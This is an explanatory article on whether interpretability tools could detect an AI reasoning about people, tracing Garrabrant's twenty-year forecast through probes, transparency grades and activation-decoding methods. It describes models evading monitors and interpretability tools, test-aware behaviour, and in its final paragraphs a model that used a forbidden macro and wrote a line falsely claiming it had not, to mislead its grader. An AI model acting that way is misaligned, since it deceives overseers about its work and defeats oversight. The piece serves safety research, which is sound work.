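# Could we tell within twenty years whether an AI is reasoning about people or only about physics?

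## Where does the twenty-year forecast come from?

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers can test what such a system does, but they understand only partly how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to understand more by examining a trained network's internals to find out what it computes. One open problem in the field is whether an observer could tell what a system is reasoning about, and in particular whether it is reasoning about people.

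The forecast comes from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In February 2021, he guessed that twenty years of real effort might make it possible to tell a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He said this in passing during a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind about alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what their operators want. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript, published that August. The guess makes little sense without the argument around it, which had begun two years earlier.

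### Why a network's reasoning is hard to read

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A language model, for instance, converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function. It repeats much the same steps in each layer, and the last layer produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next.

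The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode whatever helped produce good outputs on the training examples. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. They change with every input, so evidence of what a model is reasoning about at a given moment has to come largely from them.

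Developers can print out every weight and activation, but none of these numbers is labeled. Training selects for correct outputs and does not reward orderly computation, so a single number may play a part in many unrelated computations, and one idea may be spread across thousands of numbers. Asking the model how it reasoned is not enough, because its account is also an output, and nothing in ordinary training guarantees that the account matches the computation. In the conversation that Bensinger transcribed, Garrabrant expected training to produce "giant spaghetti code that we don't understand".

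Behaviour alone may also not show whether an AI is reasoning about people or only about physics. Suppose an engineer asks two AI systems for a bridge design. Both calculate loads and stresses, but the second also estimates which drawings this engineer tends to approve. They could produce the same drawing, even though only the second used a human model, meaning whatever inside an AI system represents people's beliefs, wishes or behaviour and lets the system predict them.

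### The 2019 case for AI without human models

Most proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly the full range of tasks people can) have the system learn what people want from their statements, choices or approval. This requires the system to model humans. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged caution about such designs and asked for more practical work on alternatives.

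Their main argument concerns independent audits. Suppose an AGI's operators want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They first run it in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time the design looks sensible and comes with supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that whether the operators should then build its design for the real city depends on whether the system models people, because the operators can only check whether a design looks good to them. If the system knows a great deal about transit and nothing about its judges, a design that looks good probably is good, since the system had no way to aim for their approval. If it also knows what its judges approve of, it can win their approval with a design that doesn't serve the city, and such a design may be easier to find than a good one. A design that looks good is therefore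 more likely to be good when the system's knowledge is about good design than when it is about approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose score becomes a worse measure of what the student knows as it rises.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that removing the human model does not entirely remove the problem, because operators who repeatedly reject flawed designs and debug the system will gradually favour versions whose flaws they miss. They judged this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, not inside the system's own search for an answer.

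Their second argument was that mistakes in building an AGI would do more damage if the system knew people well. A system can hide its activity from its operators, or manipulate them outright, much more easily if it has a good psychological model that predicts what they will overlook. A system that models people accurately is therefore close in design to one that manipulates them, and a small error might turn the first into the second. They also worried, among other things, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be capable of suffering.

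Shah found much of this unpersuasive. He responded in a comment thread in early February 2021, under the results of the *2019 Review*, a vote on posts from 2019 on the forum LessWrong. He accepted the point about manipulation but thought losing independent audits mattered far less than getting the basic design right. He also saw a tension in the audit argument. The audit checks whether a system's output meets human preferences, but a system whose output meets them already has some information about them, which is at least a partial human model.

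Kumar and Garrabrant themselves explained why avoiding human models is difficult. It is unclear how to make good use of a system without them, because someone who can prove any theorem, or manufacture anything atom by atom, still has to turn that power into a better future. Information about humans also leaks into apparently neutral tasks. A transit system is for people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever composed it. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things that people care about, and nobody knew how to automatically turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person making it. Finally, human models may be the best route to high performance, if the abilities that people want to automate are closely tied to human ways of thinking.

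They suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers have since largely taken the second approach, and the leading general-purpose models learn from enormous collections of human writing.

### An AI confined to science

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) developed the idea into a proposal called "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools to make sure it never reasons about anything else. Without complex models of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick its operators.

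The approach depends heavily on transparency tools. A capable model may infer that people exist even if the training problems leave them out, so someone has to watch for it. Even successful monitoring might not be enough. Hubinger pointed out that a model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that might consider the outside world. He also thought the best possible performers on scientific problems would likely have goals at odds with people's, so safety would depend on preventing such goals from forming in practice.

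Hubinger's verdict on the proposal's usefulness was mixed. Protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. But a model that must not think about people cannot help align AI to people. The proposal could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making that AI safer.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a closely related idea, the "behaviorist genie", which is an AI that is very good with matter and machines but models minds only in some approved, limited way. Building one might require a reliable way to detect every time the AI tries to model a human, including when it models something people have partly affected, which covers much of the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented there that the idea was so unlikely to become relevant that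 more urgent problems should come first.

### The conversation of 28 February 2021

By the time he spoke with Shah, Garrabrant had changed his main reason for wanting to avoid human models. He explained in the thread under the *2019 Review* that the hard part is drawing a boundary between good and bad behaviour. He argued that nobody needs the exact boundary, only one with all the bad behaviour outside and enough good behaviour inside to get humanity through the dangerous period. "Think about better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers, and do not even start thinking about humans" might be such a boundary, and one clear enough for people to enforce in a system much stronger than themselves. It would also exclude some harmless reasoning about people, which he was willing to accept.

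In the conversation he made the same point by arguing that modelling people is close to manipulating them. He thought a system that did the first might slide into the second, but his main concern was that an observer could not tell the two apart. He called his view of oversight very pessimistic and illustrated it with the forecast that "maybe if we really try for the next 20 years or something", people could distinguish a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from a model thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model that tries to manipulate its overseer from one that legitimately works on a human-centred task. This is why he wanted to draw the line at modelling people. If that is forbidden along with manipulation, overseers only have to tell thinking about people from thinking about physics, which seemed to him very hard but not hopeless.

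The forecast is loose. Garrabrant said "maybe", gave no probability, made the result depend on a serious effort and didn't explain why he chose twenty years, which is best read as a round figure for a long research programme. The remark is demanding in one respect, though, because an observer would have to classify reasoning about physics that exceeds any human's. The figure came up again during audience questions, when, according to Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant softened his bleaker remark about spaghetti code and this time left out the word "superintelligent". He suggested that the method might involve some measure of the information a system shares with people, a concept he said nobody had yet worked out.

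Garrabrant also used the word "transparency" broadly, for more or less anything that allows oversight. Shah asked whether it covered adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour), inspecting a network for a concept such as deception, and checking what a system would have done in other circumstances. Garrabrant answered, roughly, that it did. His forecast could therefore come true through interpretability or through another method of oversight.

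A member of the audience questioned the distinction itself, because an AI that reasons about agents in general might attack its operators without ever learning that they are human. Garrabrant found such reasoning "already scary, but not as scary", and worried that no very powerful system could do without it. Shah thought that anyone who takes this approach should probably forbid general reasoning about agents too. In that case, a tool that detects only thoughts about people would not be enough.

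### Shah's reply

Shah agreed that a model is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. But he was much more optimistic about oversight, and expected it to be good enough to keep a system that knows about people from manipulating them. He had similarly said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that it would be strange if people failed to notice an AI system deliberately hiding information from them.

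Shah also objected to treating human modelling as either present or absent. He proposed a scale from 0 to 10 and argued that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task. Sales and marketing would be near the top, and transistor design would be near the bottom even when people supply the feedback. Garrabrant replied that people who judge only a system's results may reveal little about themselves, but those who judge how it reached them convey a good deal about how humans think. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before. He guessed that feedback on how a system reached its results might multiply the human information tenfold for a physics system, a number he said he had made up, but would hardly matter for a marketing system.

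If human modelling is a matter of degree, the forecast is harder to state. A physics model trained with human feedback would contain some information about people, and an observer would have to decide how much is too much.

Shah's remaining doubts were about the whole plan. He accepted that some scientific AI works without human models, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he expected general scientific reasoning to be far easier to learn from people than from scratch, and he doubted that a system ignorant of people could do enough to make the world safe. He thought the rival approach, in which AI systems learn from human experts who themselves have AI helpers, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also did not expect a science-only system to stay safe. He mostly accepted the case for safety when the system was only somewhat smarter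 than people, but he thought a far more capable one with goals of its own might want resources, start to learn about the outside world, find people in it, and quickly learn enough to turn on them. Garrabrant did not dispute this, because he wanted such systems only for a limited period. He thought there was a small but not negligible chance that they could save the world, and argued that a neglected approach with different risks deserved some of the field's attention.

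The twenty years, counted from the day of the conversation, end in February 2041. As of October 2026, a little over fourteen remain. Garrabrant's guess assumed that people would really try, so a failure by 2041 would not show that he was wrong if the field had put little work into the problem.

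## What would have to be shown for the forecast to come true?

Garrabrant did not say what would count as telling the two kinds of thinking apart. He wanted overseers to enforce a rule against thinking about people. In Bensinger's transcript, he describes this as running a system, watching it carefully and ensuring that it doesn't reason about humans. A model might break the rule in the middle of its work on physics, so it might not be enough to distinguish a model working on physics from one working on a question about people, though that may be all his remark literally requires.

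Overseers would therefore have to support two kinds of claim. A detection claim is that a model reasoned about people on a given input, and one solid piece of evidence can establish it. An absence claim is that the model did not, with a stated chance of error, and supporting it takes evidence about everything relevant that the model computed.

### Four levels of success

The four levels below are this reference's own device, not a standard scale in the field.

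- Level 1: an observer can detect human-related content in a model.
- Level 2: an observer can show that the model uses this content.
- Level 3: an observer can support an absence claim for a current frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day.
- Level 4: an observer can support an absence claim for a model more capable than the people overseeing it.

Levels 1 and 2 differ because a network can carry information that it never uses. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one property off a network's activations, and the probe can identify which engineer will judge a bridge design. The engineer's name may have been in the input without affecting the drawing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) restate Harding's three criteria for calling a pattern of activations a representation.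 The activations have to carry information about the property, which a successful probe shows. The model has to use that information, so that deleting it makes the model worse at its task. The activations also have to be capable of misrepresenting. If a researcher copies in activations from a run where the property holds, the model should become more likely to treat the present input as having it too. For the bridge, the researcher would copy in activations from a run for a different engineer and check whether the drawing shifts towards that engineer's taste.

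A probe alone can reach level 1. Level 2 requires causal interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes whether the output changes. No number of successes at level 2 is enough to reach level 3, because each concerns only a part of the network that a researcher chose to examine, and the human model might be in a part that nobody examined.

Garrabrant's wording requires level 4, because he spoke of "superintelligent" thoughts about physics. His later wording left that word out, so level 3 might be enough for it. But he had opened the conversation by saying that his claim was about a "super capable system" working in a domain like physics, and a rule that overseers could enforce only on weaker systems would not have served his purpose.

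### How the levels compare with Hubinger's tech tree

Hubinger, who had earlier described the STEM AI proposal, published a more detailed scale in June 2022. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* sets out eight grades of transparency, some of which depend on others.

Hubinger distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a part of a model and understanding it. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether a certain structure exists anywhere in it. He also distinguishes ordinary models from deceptive ones, by which he means models that understand their training well enough to play along with it. The right-hand column below gives the nearest of the four levels.

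| Grade | What the tools can do | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Explain how those parts developed during training | None |
| 3 | Still read parts correctly after developers train the model on the tools' readings | None |
| 4 | Tell whether a structure or a piece of knowledge exists anywhere in a non-deceptive model | 3 |
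| 5 | Explain how such model-wide properties developed | None |
| 6 | Reliably stop a non-deceptive model from thinking in a certain way | Beyond 3 |
| 7 | Establish model-wide properties even in a model that tries to evade the tools | 4 |
| 8 | Train the deception out of such a model | Beyond 4 |

The match is loose because Hubinger sorts models by whether they deceive, while levels 3 and 4 are defined by capability. A model could surpass its overseers at physics without tending to mislead them, but the overseers could not assume this. Hubinger points out that people who had only grades 4 and 5 could not tell whether their model was deceptive, and so would not know whether those grades were enough. If a current frontier model could hide its reasoning, even level 3 might require grade 7.

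Hubinger thinks grade 7 is harder than grade 6 because the tools have to withstand a model that can plan, rather than only a training procedure that improves the model by small, simple steps. Such a model could evade the tools without detailed knowledge of its own activations, for example by rarely thinking about deception, or by resolving to behave well until something very strange happens. He compares this with lie detection, and guesses that people could learn to fool any lie detector that present-day neuroscience could produce.

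Hubinger also describes a way around the problem, called precursor checking. Developers identify something a model would need before it could deceive anyone, such as the ability to plan far ahead, and make sure the model never develops it. A ban on human models could work in the same way, since a system that knows nothing about its overseers would struggle to deceive them, and grade 6 might then be enough. Hubinger's condition is that the precursor must be necessary for deception. A ban on human models would fail that condition if a system could attack its operators using only general reasoning about agents, as a member of Garrabrant's audience suggested.

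Garrabrant sketched a method that would need grade 6. Developers who want a credit-scoring system to ignore race can test whether race can be recovered from its last layer, then train the system until it can't be. He wanted a much better version of this for thoughts about humans. It would have to be better because, as Hubinger's grades 3 and 6 show, a model trained to pass a tool's test may learn to evade the tool and keep thinking about humans.

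### Why shared information is too low a bar

The measure behind Garrabrant's suggestion is mutual information. It had already appeared in *Thoughts on Human Models*, where Kumar and Garrabrant argued that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Write Z for the state of a model, H for some fact about people, and U for uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy. Then:

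I(Z;H) = U(H) − U(H given Z)

This is zero only when Z and H are statistically independent. Few useful models would pass this test, because people affect most of what models are about.

A model that controls the cooling of a meeting room can carry information about people even if it responds only to heat. Suppose a meeting is under way half of the time, and a computer in the room runs half of the time, regardless of the meetings. Each adds one unit of heat, so the total heat, P, is 0, 1 or 2 units. The model measures the heat and sets the cooling to match. A setting of 0 means there is no meeting, and a setting of 2 means there is one. When the setting is 1, which happens half of the time, a meeting is as likely as not. Seeing the setting therefore reduces the uncertainty about the meeting from one bit to half a bit on average, so I(Z;H) is half a bit.

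Donald Hobson, a member of the audience in 2021, raised this objection. He suggested counting roughly what a model's state reveals about people to an observer who already knows "a bunch of physics" and other general facts. The formula becomes:

I(Z;H|P) = U(H given P) − U(H given P and Z)

In the meeting room, both terms are half a bit. The model computes the cooling setting from the heat alone, so the setting tells someone who already knows the heat nothing more about the meeting, and I(Z;H|P) is zero. Suppose another model has also learned exactly when the staff meet. Its state reveals whether a meeting is on even when the heat is 1 unit, so the last term drops to zero and I(Z;H|P) is half a bit. The conditional test therefore distinguishes a model that responds only to heat from one that also has information about the staff.

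I(Z;H|P) can be zero even when a model is reasoning about people. If P included the position of every atom in the room, it would settle whether a meeting was on, and no model could add anything, whatever it was reasoning about. Somebody therefore has to decide which physical facts to include in P. A more serious problem is that a model might receive only a long record of the heat, deduce the staff's habits from it and plan around them. Everything this model knows follows from P, so I(Z;H|P) is zero again.

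Standard information theory ignores the computation needed to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with an opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard measure, the messages already contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Decrypting them adds no information by that measure, although in practice the messages can't be read until someone does.

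Garrabrant accepted that mutual information was not the right measure and told Hobson that the right concept might be a "logical mutual information", which nobody had invented yet. Hobson later defended the conventional kind, arguing that a good deal of random noise went into human psychology. Presumably he meant that nobody could derive such accidents from physics alone, so a system that reflects them must have learned them from people. Garrabrant answered that mutual information is intractable to calculate. He agreed that it also requires a probability distribution, which is hard to specify for one particular network and one particular human species. Hobson suggested computable approximations, but Garrabrant thought someone would still have to work out which ones.

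Xu and colleagues had already published a partial answer. They define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

I_V(X→Y) = U_V(Y) − U_V(Y given X)

Here U_V is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, calculation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. The model that deduces the staff's habits from the heat record does something similar, because a simple probe might be able to extract those habits from the model's activations but not from the record itself.

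*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what activations add to a baseline. A researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the activations. The difference in performance estimates the usable information that only the activations provide. With physical facts as the baseline, this method would be a practical form of Hobson's proposal and could detect the model that inferred the staff's habits.

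However, the answer depends on the probe. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the measure but calls it "observer-relative", and a stronger probe might find something that a simple one misses. The same paper notes that estimates assume the test data come from the same distribution as the data used to fit the predictor. An overseer who wants to know what a model will think about in new physics problems cannot rely on that assumption.

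### What should count as thinking about people?

Even a perfect measure would need a rule for borderline cases. Treating a person as 100 watts of heat or 80 kilograms of load does not require a human model, because the calculation involves no beliefs, wishes or behaviour. But when pedestrians adjust their steps on a swaying footbridge, an engineer needs a human model to predict what they will do. Knowing this would hardly help a system manipulate anyone. However, Garrabrant was willing to forbid some harmless reasoning, and a judge in 2041 would find it easier to apply a rule that covers all predictions of behaviour than one that covers only those that might help with manipulation.

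The judge would also need a threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any interpretation of a network holds only at some chosen precision, and using Shah's scale from 0 to 10 requires a similar choice. Anyone who claims that a kind of reasoning is absent should therefore say how small its influence on the model's answer must be to count as none.

Reasoning about agents in general is harder to classify. If a system reasons about "whoever controls this computer", it is reasoning about its overseers even if it has never learned that they are human, so a fair test should count this as reasoning about people. Abstract game theory with no link to the system's own situation is closer to mathematics. A test could leave it out, but with some risk, because the system could use the same methods against a real opponent.

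Other cases arise because people write the problems. In an exam question about a falling ball, the numbers may have been chosen because the examiner likes neat answers. A model that just solves the equations has not reasoned about the examiner, even though its input carries information about one. If the model rejects an awkward result because examiners prefer round numbers, then it has reasoned about the examiner. Only a test of whether the model uses this information can separate the two runs, which is another reason level 1 is not enough.

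Models trained on human text pose the broadest difficulty. Their weights contain models of people whether or not a task uses them, so a useful test has to examine the activations in a particular run. It also has to separate finding an answer from presenting it, since a model may work out a physics result without reasoning about people and then reason about what its reader will understand. The simplest rule is to ask whether information about people affected the result itself. A stricter rule would also cover the explanation, but few models that write for people would satisfy it.

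### Who supplies the right answers?

To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need examples they can label with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception. Their paper defines this as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and it is hard to tell apart from simpler behaviour. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will believe, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical.

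A similar doubt would arise about whether an AI is modelling people. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. Its developers deliberately rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or just acquired a habit of harsh description. Likewise, a bridge-design model trained on an engineer's approval might learn to draw neat diagrams without representing anyone's taste. A researcher could test this by changing what the model is told about the engineer and checking whether the diagrams change to suit.

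Runs that involve reasoning about people should be easier to label than deception, because a researcher can set a task that nobody could solve without predicting what some person will do. Runs that certainly involve no such reasoning are harder to find. A system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself is a good source, and Garrabrant named Go as a case where a system needs no human model. But such systems are narrow, and a detector that works on them may fail on a large language model. Smith and colleagues note that machine learning methods developed in simple settings have often carried over to complex ones, but that researchers need complex, well-labelled examples to check whether a given method does.

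### What error rates would be good enough?

An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 physics run in 1,000 involves reasoning about people, and that a detector catches 99% of these runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 runs, 100 involve people. The detector catches 99 of them and also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, about 91% of the alarms would be correct.

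The silent runs look much better, since only one of the 98,902 involves people. But the absence of an alarm would be nearly conclusive only if the 99% figure held. If the detector caught only the obvious cases, or if the model had learned to avoid it, the silent runs could include most of the reasoning the overseer was worried about.

Overseers who don't know how common such reasoning is might estimate it by testing. Suppose they examine 3,000 runs and detect nothing. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no case in 3,000 independent runs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about 3 million runs.

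The calculation assumes that the detector misses nothing. If it catches half of the cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and if it catches a tenth, the limit rises to 1%. Nobody can state a limit without knowing what share of cases the detector catches. The detector in the earlier example could not have produced this result, since its 1% false-alarm rate would lead to about 30 alarms in 3,000 runs with nothing to detect. The test runs also have to resemble later use. A model that behaves well until something very strange happens, as in Hubinger's example, would pass any number of ordinary tests.

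### Four questions for 2041

Each question below has a deadline of 28 February 2041, twenty years after the conversation. An independent team prepares each test and keeps the labels secret until the results are in. The thresholds are a matter of choice, but someone has to set them in advance.

- **Level 1.** On tasks whose wording never mentions people, can any method identify the runs in which a frontier model draws on information about people, catching at least 99% of them with at most 1% false alarms?
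- **Level 2.** Can researchers change only the activations that they believe represent a particular person's beliefs or wishes, and shift a frontier model's answers in a direction they announced beforehand in at least nine runs out of ten, without making the model worse at physics problems that involve nobody?
- **Level 3.** An opposing team secretly builds reasoning about people into 3,000 of a frontier model's physics runs. Can auditors refuse to clear every one of them, while clearing at least nine in ten of comparable runs that the team has good independent grounds to consider free of such reasoning?
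- **Level 4.** Can auditors pass the level 3 test on a model that outperforms the best human physicists, after the opposing team has also trained the model to evade their tools? If no such model exists by the deadline, the question lapses.

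## Can today's tools detect that a model is reasoning about people?

Researchers have reached level 1 for several kinds of information about people, such as a user's background or the beliefs of a character in a story. They have reached level 2 only in narrow settings, mostly short stories and staged tests. Their detectors are far less reliable than the first question for 2041 requires, and often fail on data unlike the data used to build them.

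### How a linear probe works

The simplest of these tools is the linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a bridge-design model is drawing on information about the engineer who will judge its work. She starts with labelled examples: a few hundred prompts where the answer depends on the engineer's taste, labelled 1, and a few hundred where it doesn't, labelled 0. She runs the model on each prompt and records its activations at one layer and one position in the text. Each recording is a list of numbers, h. A computer then searches for a list of coefficients w, as long as h, and a single number b, that bring the score

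σ(w·h + b)

close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A real h has thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. An activation h = (2, 1) gives a sum of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a score of about 0.82. With h = (0, 1), the sum is −1.5 and the score is about 0.18. The probe would therefore classify the first run as involving the engineer and the second as not involving the engineer.

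Next, the researcher tests the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it. Researchers often summarize the result with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Even a perfect AUC would reach only level 1, and the probe may have relied on something correlated with the label, such as prompt length. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the size and direction of the change, and lets the model finish. With α = −1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and its score falls to about 0.15. Moving against w always lowers the score, so this fall isn't evidence that the model uses the information. The researcher needs to see the drawing change more than it would after a random change to h of the same size.

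Alignment researchers sometimes distinguish clues about a model's thinking from a full understanding of what it does, why and how. Probes provide clues. For example, a blueberry classifier might give a useful hint that an AI is thinking about blueberries, and somebody could build a similar classifier for every word in the dictionary. But the blueberry classifier might miss an AI that imagines blueberries without seeing any. A clue can be enough to claim detection if an intervention supports it.

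### How models keep track of beliefs

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to infer a user's age, sex and education from a chatbot's activations, and Zhu and colleagues reported that language models represent the beliefs of others. Later work has examined how models use such information.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model then had to say what one of them believes a container holds. In one story the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In a companion story the drinks are different, the characters and containers appear in the opposite order, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers ran the model on both stories, then copied its activations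 at the last position of the companion story into its run on the first story.

Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original story. The copied activations must therefore have carried something like "the first drink", which the model used a few layers later to look up the drink's name.

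This is strong evidence at level 2, though only for templated stories that the model already answered correctly. It is weaker evidence of a human model, because a label such as "the first drink" would work just as well for tracking two tanks and two valves, and Prakash and colleagues think that models use this kind of lookup widely. Another of their findings is closer to reasoning about minds. If the story says that one character can watch the other, the model forms a tag linking the two and uses it to retrieve what the watcher would have seen.

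### Do models have separate parts for reasoning about minds?

A detector would be easier to build if a model used particular units, meaning single numbers in its activations, for reasoning about minds. Neuroscientists have identified brain regions that respond to such reasoning. They did this by comparing people's brain activity during two kinds of story. In one, a person holds a false belief about something, such as where they left their keys. In the other, a photograph or printed timetable is out of date. Both involve information that no longer matches the world, but only the first involves a mind.

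*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 language models rely on the units that respond most to false beliefs when they answer questions about beliefs. The researchers used ten false-belief stories and ten control stories to find the top 1% of these units in each model, then set them to zero. On three collections of belief questions, this did no more damage than removing random units or the least responsive ones. In all three collections, removing units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic hurt performance more than removing the "belief" units did. The units that respond most to stories about beliefs are therefore not necessarily the ones a model needs to understand them.

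Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using 100 new stories of each kind and 20 models. Removing the units they found lowered performance on questions about mental states more than removing an equal number of the units that responded least to the contrast. But the difference was small. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the units they found lowered performance by 0.25, while removing the least responsive units lowered it by about 0.19, or three quarters as much.

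In further tests on some of the models, removing the same units also tended to impair entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where in a text. This fits Prakash and colleagues' findings. Models seem to reason about beliefs partly with machinery that also tracks objects, so activity in that machinery would be a poor sign that a model is thinking about people.

### Can probes tell when a model suspects a test?

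Test awareness is a natural case of reasoning about people, because someone set the test and will judge the result. It also matters for safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, with one probe for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. Each probe used a direction, w, calculated by subtracting the average activations on examples of ordinary use from the average on test-like examples. To guard against accidental cues, the study compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only surface features, such as prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to a range of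 models whose weights anyone can download.

The labels in such experiments describe the text, so a probe could learn to tell exam-like prompts from ordinary ones even if the model never treated them differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a stricter test that uses a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a trait researchers want to study. This model sometimes emits a marker, and the probes had to predict from its activations whether it would.

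The best of ten probes reached a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. An AUC of 0.66 means that the probe ranks a positive case above a negative one about two times in three, which is far below the standard of the first question for 2041. On two of the four sets, its result was statistically compatible with guessing. Probes made by subtracting averages had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these scored 0.93 on one set of prompts and below 0.5 on another, so testing it only on the first set would have made it look excellent.

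The layers where probes work best also vary between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes built for six models from 16 pairs of prompts. In five models, the probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, probes built the standard way worked only in the first few layers and performed close to chance in the rest.

### Turning activations into text

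A probe detects only the property that researchers trained it to detect. Some newer tools instead describe activations in ordinary language. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes in an activation from another model and answers questions about it. Researchers train it on activations from texts where they already know the answers, so they can't be sure that it also works on other texts.

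In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles but were cautious about them. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's test scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers, and a question can itself suggest a plausible answer. The researchers thought their simple training method had probably made both problems worse.

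Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild h. Write ĥ for the rebuilt activation and h̄ for the average activation. Training reduces the distance between h and ĥ, and the measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

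Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The trained versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If the second copy can rebuild most of h from the text, the text presumably contains much of the information in h.

But the score does not reward a text for being true, and the texts contain many false statements about what the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several positions. The first copy is also a capable language model, so it might infer something about a person that the original model never inferred.

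The researchers therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead, though the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

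One of their cases involves a guess about a user. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found a likely cause in training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The descriptions had pointed them towards a real fault, but such data could have taught the model to link certain phrases with Russian answers without representing anyone's native language.

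Another case closely resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that aim for approval. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was reasoning about whoever or whatever would grade the work, and meant the line to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

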